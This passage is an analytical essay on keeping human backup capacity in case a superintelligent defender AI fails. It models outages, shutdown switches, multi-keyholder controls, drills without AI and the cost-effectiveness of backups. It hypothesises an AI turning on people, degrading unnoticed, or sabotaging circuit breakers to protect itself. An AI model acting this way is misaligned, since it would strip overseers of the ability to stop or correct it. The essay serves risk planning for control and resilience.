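Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the AI has replaced a manual process and people have dismantled that process or let it decay. A real fallback has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep their skills. In one of his examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a call centre that could take over. If managers shrink the call centre to save money, it eventually cannot handle all the calls, although the firm's written plan may still list it as the fallback.

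A backup that is unlikely to work can be worse than none, because people may take risks in the belief that it will. Suppose officials would normally insist on a defender with a 1 per cent chance of failing. They accept one with a 3 per cent chance because they believe the backup would work four times out of five, which would reduce the risk of disaster to 0.6 per cent. If the backup would actually work only one time in ten, the risk is 2.7 per cent, nearly three times what they would have accepted without it.

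### Dangerous skills and a dangerous switch

People who can study an engineered virus may also be able to make one. If a country keeps 2,000 such specialists, and each has a one in a million chance per year of causing a disaster through malice or carelessness, they will cause one every 500 years on average. A working defender might prevent most of these disasters, but during an outage nobody would be watching the specialists as closely.

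Their laboratories could also be useful to a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher suggests regulations to monitor bioengineering equipment, because AI catastrophe scenarios commonly involve engineered pathogens. A backup that relies on respirators, clean air and sequencing carries less of this risk, since few of its staff need to know how to grow or alter a virus. Defensive AI skills are harder to separate from dangerous ones, because engineers who could repair the defender or build a fallback AI might also be able to build a rival.

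The switch that turns off the defender creates another danger. A hostile government or a rival AI could use it to start an outage, and anyone who seized it could blackmail the world by threatening to do so. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect an AI by default if they are compromised. This stops the AI from protecting itself by sabotaging a breaker, but it also means an attacker could disable a loyal defender just by damaging one. He also considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the harshest shutdowns, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

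Requiring several people to agree makes misuse less likely, but it also makes it more likely that they will fail to act. Suppose five people hold keys. In a given year, each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to use the key wrongly. In a real emergency, each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing:

| Keys needed | Chance of wrongful switch-off in a year | Chance that switch-off fails in an emergency |
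|---|---|---|
| One of five | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three keys seems a good compromise, as long as one forged warning couldn't fool all the keyholders at once.

### One month a year without AI

Imagine that a country with a working defender runs its pandemic response without AI every June. Human staff analyse the samples, trace contacts and send out supplies. The defender analyses the same samples, but the staff can't see its results until July.

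The staff would get some practice, though probably not enough to stay expert. A month is about 8 per cent of the year. In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing 10 per cent of tasks without AI raised people's ability by 37 per cent but left it at about a fifth of full competence.

The comparison in July may be more valuable. If officials hide twenty invented outbreaks in the samples, they can count how many the staff and the defender each missed. But if a fault began in the defender just after one exercise, they might not find it for eleven months. Working without AI for two or three days every month would take about the same time in total and reveal a fault within about four weeks, but it wouldn't show whether tired staff could keep going for a whole month.

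The health minister would also have seen the country manage for a month, so she might be more willing to switch off a defender she doubted. She still wouldn't know whether the country could manage for a year, or whether its power grid would work. The exercise would hardly deter a superintelligent adversary, which could choose another month or another weapon.

Paying 5,000 extra staff $10,000 each for the month would cost $50 million, and the exercise might also lead to deaths. Suppose a dangerous outbreak begins once every twenty years on average, and responding without AI leads to 12,000 more deaths. One outbreak in twelve would begin in June, so the exercise would cause an average of 50 more deaths a year.

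Suppose also that the defender has a 1 per cent chance each year of stopping for fifteen years. An outbreak has about a 53 per cent chance of occurring during such an outage, so each year has about a 1 in 190 chance of starting an outage in which the staff must face an outbreak alone. To make up for the 50 lives lost each year, the staff's practice would have to save about 9,500 people in the first outbreak of an outage. If the defender's chance of stopping were only 0.1 per cent a year, the practice would have to save about 95,000.

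The country could make the exercise much safer by letting an umpire read the defender's results and call off the exercise if they showed a real outbreak. If infections double every three days, an outbreak is twice as large after a three-day delay but about 25 times as large after two weeks.

If the exercise were held every June, a terrorist would know when to release a virus. Changing the date without warning would reduce that risk and test the staff better, because they couldn't ask the defender to fill the warehouses and plan the shifts in May. Practising on harmless samples would avoid teaching more people to handle dangerous viruses. The switch for the exercise should disconnect only the country's pandemic response, so that an operator's mistake couldn't turn off the whole defender.

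A successful exercise could still make officials overconfident. Staff who cope during a quiet month might fail in a real epidemic with a third of them ill, so officials shouldn't treat that success as a reason to accept a less reliable defender.

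## In which failures is human capacity worth having?

How much to spend on a human backup depends on which failures it would help with. The table below combines six ways a defender could fail with four situations people might face afterwards. Each cell gives the highest standard of success that people could plausibly reach if they had prepared, with the main reason or condition. "None" means they would probably meet none of the three standards. The row for a defeated defender assumes that the attacking AI survives. If the two AIs destroy each other, people are in the same position as if the defender had stopped.

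| Failure | Hostile AI | Engineered pathogen | Natural hazard | No immediate threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender turns on people | None: it already has the robots | Recovery, if it breaks down before finding every remote group | Recovery, if it breaks down while some people can still farm | Recovery, if it breaks down; until then people live on its terms |
| Someone captures it | None: nobody can outfight it | Holding out, if people later remove the captors; filters work whoever rules | Holding out, if people later remove the captors, who fear asteroids too | Holding out, if people remove the captors early |
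| An attacker defeats it | None: people face the AI that won | Recovery, if the victor leaves and remote groups survive | Recovery, if the victor leaves and the war spared enough farmland | Recovery, if the victor leaves without guarding the Earth |
| It stops | Holding out, if people catch a rival at about human level | Holding out against an airborne virus, with stored respirators | Holding out: people can ration food and run grids by hand | Holding out, if people can run the water and food supply |
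| It degrades unnoticed | Holding out, if people watch for rivals themselves | Holding out, if human laboratories spot the outbreak | Holding out: observatories work without it | Holding out: planted tests can expose the fault |
| People withdraw it | Holding out, if a separate fallback AI is ready | Holding out, if people fill the stores first | Full replacement for large asteroids, holding out for the rest | Full replacement of routine work, after a gradual handover |

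### The cells people would dispute

The three entries of "none" in the hostile AI column are the sceptics' strongest evidence. Gruetzemacher would challenge them. He thinks researchers have written little about what to do after losing control of an AI because they assume nothing could be done. He proposes, among other things, that every autonomous robot should need regular permission from hardware that people control, and should stop if the permission doesn't arrive. If all of a defender's robots worked this way, it would lose them soon after it turned on people. But a defender that ran the factories might have had years to build robots without the restriction, so the proposal justifies changing an entry only if people had also kept control of manufacturing.

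The row for capture uses "holding out" loosely, since holding out normally makes sense only when there is no superintelligent enemy at large. People can't outfight a captured defender, but they might not have to, because its captors are human and can quarrel, lose their nerve or die. If people removed the captors, they would have the defender back. Removing them becomes less likely every year they stay in power, and a sceptic could reasonably write "none" in all four cells.

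If the defender stops, how much human capacity helps against a hostile AI depends on how that AI began. People with monitoring and a containment plan have a fair chance against an AI that somebody has just built on ordinary rented servers, but very little chance against a dormant superintelligence that the defender had been suppressing.

The pathogen cell in the same row is right for an airborne virus that soon makes people ill. But mirror bacteria could persist in the soil, and against them we should hope for no more than recovery by small sheltered groups.

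The entries for unnoticed degradation are more fragile than they look, because each requires people to do some of the defender's work while it still seems to be working. Gan and Gan caution that keeping human checkers practiced doesn't establish protection against unknown kinds of failure or against errors that people can't evaluate. For example, a laboratory that sequences its own samples can catch an outbreak that the defender missed, but not a mistake in science that no human understands.

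Withdrawal may require the most human capacity of any row in the table, although it seems the easiest. If people plan to switch the defender back on or build a better one, they only have to hold out until then. If they withdraw it because they no longer want to live under any superintelligence, they need to replace it fully, against every threat, indefinitely. The table lists full replacement as possible for large asteroids because astronomers have already mapped most of them, and a cooperative defender could finish the map and build the necessary spacecraft before it was withdrawn. Nobody has a comparable plan for pathogens or hostile AI.

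The recovery entries are uncertain for a different reason. In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt was asked how likely a collapsed civilisation would be to go extinct if nothing was hunting the survivors. He thought years of research might lead him to a figure above 10 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. He suspected the biggest unknown was how the survivors would govern themselves, and he couldn't say whether a nuclear war, for example, would leave them hostile or determined to cooperate.

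*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* allows for further collapses after a recovery, and treats spreading to other stars as the outcome that matters.

### A model of what the backup is worth

A table can't show whether a backup is worth its cost, because it doesn't say how likely each failure is. Let *g* be the amount by which the backup lowers the chance of existential catastrophe, given that the defender has failed. To find it, multiply each failure's share of all failures by the drop that the backup brings in that failure, and add up the results. Grouping the six failures into hostile and non-hostile ones gives

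*g* = (hostile share × drop in hostile failures) + (non-hostile share × drop in non-hostile failures).

Nobody knows these numbers. The two sets below are invented, one to represent a sceptic and the other a supporter of the backup:

| | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that are hostile | 90% | 50% |
| Drop in hostile failures | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Drop in non-hostile failures | 0.10 | 0.30 |
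| *g* | 0.011 | 0.16 |

The sceptic's *g* is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0109, and the supporter's is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16, about fifteen times larger. Yet in both cases more than 90% of the benefit comes from non-hostile failures, even though the sceptic thinks only one failure in ten is non-hostile. Someone who accepts either set of numbers should design the backup mainly for outages.

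The money could also go towards making the defender less likely to fail. Let *f* be the chance that it fails, and *L* the chance that a failure ends in existential catastrophe if there is no backup. The risk without a backup is *f* × *L*, and with one it is *f* × (*L* − *g*). Cutting *f* by a fraction *r* instead gives *f* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The two are equally good when

*r* = *g*/*L*.

If the sceptic's *L* is 0.95, the backup is worth as much as cutting the chance of failure by about 1 per cent. If the supporter's *L* is 0.65, it is worth as much as cutting that chance by about 25 per cent. If engineers could prevent 5 per cent of failures with the same money, the sceptic should fund the engineers and the supporter should fund the backup.

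These cuts are relative, so both absolute improvements shrink as the defender becomes more reliable. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a century, the sceptic's backup would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 4.75 per cent to about 4.70 per cent, and the supporter's would lower it from 3.25 per cent to 2.45 per cent.

The model also leaves out any good or harm the backup does before a failure. On the sceptic's estimates, even a small early harm would outweigh the backup's later benefit. If building it raised the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 5.1, people would be better off without it. On the supporter's, the chance could rise to 6.6 per cent before the backup did more harm than good.

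### Which number matters most

One way to find the most important input is to give each side the other's numbers, one at a time. Changing the share of hostile failures also changes *L*, so the calculation needs a value of *L* for each kind of failure. The sceptic's *L* of 0.95 results if every hostile failure and half of the non-hostile ones would end in catastrophe without a backup. The supporter's 0.65 results if nine in ten hostile failures and four in ten non-hostile ones would.

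| Number borrowed from the other side | Backup's worth to the sceptic, as a cut in failures | Backup's worth to the supporter, as a cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 25% |
| Share of failures that are hostile | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Drop in hostile failures | 2.9% | 23% |
| Drop in non-hostile failures | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The estimated share of failures that are hostile affects the result most for both sides. If the sceptic adopts the supporter's estimate, the backup becomes about six times as valuable to the sceptic. If the supporter adopts the sceptic's, its value to the supporter falls by more than three quarters. A gap remains between them, but much of their disagreement about the backup comes from disagreeing about how defenders fail. The estimate of how much the backup helps in an outage has the second-largest effect.

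How much a backup lowers the chance of catastrophe in hostile failures hardly matters to the supporter, but the sceptic shouldn't ignore it. When nine failures in ten are hostile, a drop of just over one percentage point would do as much good as the backup does in all the outages. A sceptic who is confident that the drop is 0.001 and not 0.01 needs a reason, and the only reasons available are arguments about an opponent nobody has yet faced.

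The hostile share of failures can also change over time. In an earlier example, better engineering raised it from one in five to about seven in ten. With the supporter's drops, that would lower *g* from 0.24 to 0.10. Good engineering would therefore make the backup less valuable, both by making failures rarer and by making a larger share of them hostile.

### If lesser disasters count

In the analysis so far, a failure that kills two billion people has no weight if the survivors recover. Most people would count it as a loss, and counting it can change the answer a great deal.

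A more extreme sceptic also thinks that 90 per cent of failures are hostile, but believes that people always eventually recover from the others. The backup then prevents existential catastrophe only through its tiny effect in hostile failures, so *g* falls to 0.0009, which is worth a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of failure. But suppose that a non-hostile failure would kill two billion people without a backup and 500 million with one, and that an existential catastrophe would kill all eight billion. Measured in deaths, the backup saves an average of about 157 million lives per failure, out of 7.4 billion expected deaths. That is worth a cut of about 2 per cent, some twenty times as much as when only existential catastrophe is counted.

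This sceptic would still prefer prevention if engineers could stop one failure in twenty for the same money. The change matters most if the engineers have already made the cheap improvements to the defender, and each further cut in failures costs far more than respirators and grain.

Lesser disasters arguably also matter to someone who cares mainly about extinction. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that a civilisation that handles them well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when a worse threat arrives. A society that lost two billion people in an outage might never build another defender, or might build one hastily.

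### Prevention, response and resilience

The model compares one backup with one programme of prevention, but a government could pay for some of each. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a method for dividing the money. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe becomes a severe global one, and resilience makes it less likely that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction. The risk of extinction is

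chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

If the catastrophe is the defender's failure, prevention means testing, securing and repairing the defender. The response layer contains most independent human capacity, including respirators, sequencing laboratories, hand-operated power grids and plans for containing a rival. Shelters, seed stores, archives and subsistence farmers belong to the resilience layer. The paper covers only extinction, but the same multiplication works for any existential catastrophe. *L* is then the second chance multiplied by the third.

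Because the three chances multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which chance people can halve the most times for a given sum of money, and ignoring how many percentage points each measure removes. Suppose that a non-hostile failure has an 80 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that a global catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of becoming existential, which makes 40 per cent overall. If respirators and trained grid crews halve the first chance, and seeds and archives halve the second, the overall chance falls to 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. This is the drop of 0.30 that the supporter assumed for such failures. The two halvings contribute equally, although the first removes 40 percentage points and the second removes 25.

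The rule discourages spending on a layer that is almost certain to fail. For a large asteroid, the paper suggests deflection and food production but not response, because after impact there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global.

Cotton-Barratt explains the reasoning with dice in the interview with Koehler and colleagues. In his example, people survive only if five ten-sided dice all come up one, so the chance of disaster is 99.999 per cent. If they work hard on one die, so that any number from one to five will do, survival becomes five times as likely, but the chance of disaster is still 99.995 per cent. The same effort at an earlier stage, where the risk might be 10 per cent, could halve the whole risk.

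A hostile failure probably resembles the dice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a threat that deliberately tries to reach everyone an "agency risk". They point out that such an adversary can anticipate the survivors' plans and respond to them. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt said that if an AI had already gained much of the world's power and didn't want people around, he would put no effort into the last stage. He would try to stop the AI from going wrong, or contain it while the damage was small. He also called this scenario a cartoon, and thought it might describe only a small fraction of the ways AI could go badly.

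For hostile failures, then, the framework supports the sceptic. Nearly all the money should go to prevention, and the rest to containing rivals before they grow. For non-hostile failures, each layer has a decent chance of working, so the paper recommends spending on all three. The first purchases in any layer are usually the most effective, so a government that has already done the cheap work on the defender may gain more from its first stock of respirators than from another round of tests. Spreading the money this way makes sense only for large budgets, because a small one may run out before returns on the best layer fall below those on the others.

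The layers may be less independent than the multiplication implies. Sienicki and Sienicki, who also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of avoiding the worst outcome afterwards, warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident gets through only when the holes line up. A common-cause failure lines up the holes by disabling several measures at once.

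The formula allows for this as long as people estimate the later chances correctly. That means estimating how likely the response is to fail when the defender has just failed, the power may be off, and the trained staff may be cut off from their data.

Measures within a layer can also work against one another. Jehn and colleagues find that isolation, growing enough food at home, good government and decentralisation are the features that most often help a region through a global catastrophe, but that many of them conflict. An island can keep out a virus by closing its ports, but may need them open after an eruption ruins its harvest.

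The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layers of independent safeguards for present-day AI, but says they mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about systemic risks. A society's slow loss of the ability to live without its defender is arguably a systemic risk.

A few researchers have tried to estimate whether resilience or AI safety is better value for money. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues studied preparations for a sudden worldwide loss of electricity and industry. People would face much the same situation if a defender that ran everything stopped. The researchers were 50 to 88 per cent confident that spending about $40 million on these preparations would do more good than spending it on AI safety. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global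 catastrophes* makes a similar comparison for foods that can be produced with little sunlight. One version of its model, based partly on a survey of researchers, gives about 84 per cent confidence that even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on such foods is better value than AI safety.

These results rely heavily on judgement, and Denkenberger works on such foods himself. The results also concern a world without a defender, where few people have done this kind of work and the first measures are cheap. Denkenberger and colleagues still conclude that AI safety is the more important of the two and should receive more money in total. The halving rule would lead to the same position for a defender, with most of the budget spent on keeping it from failing and a much smaller sum, spent early, on being able to live without it.
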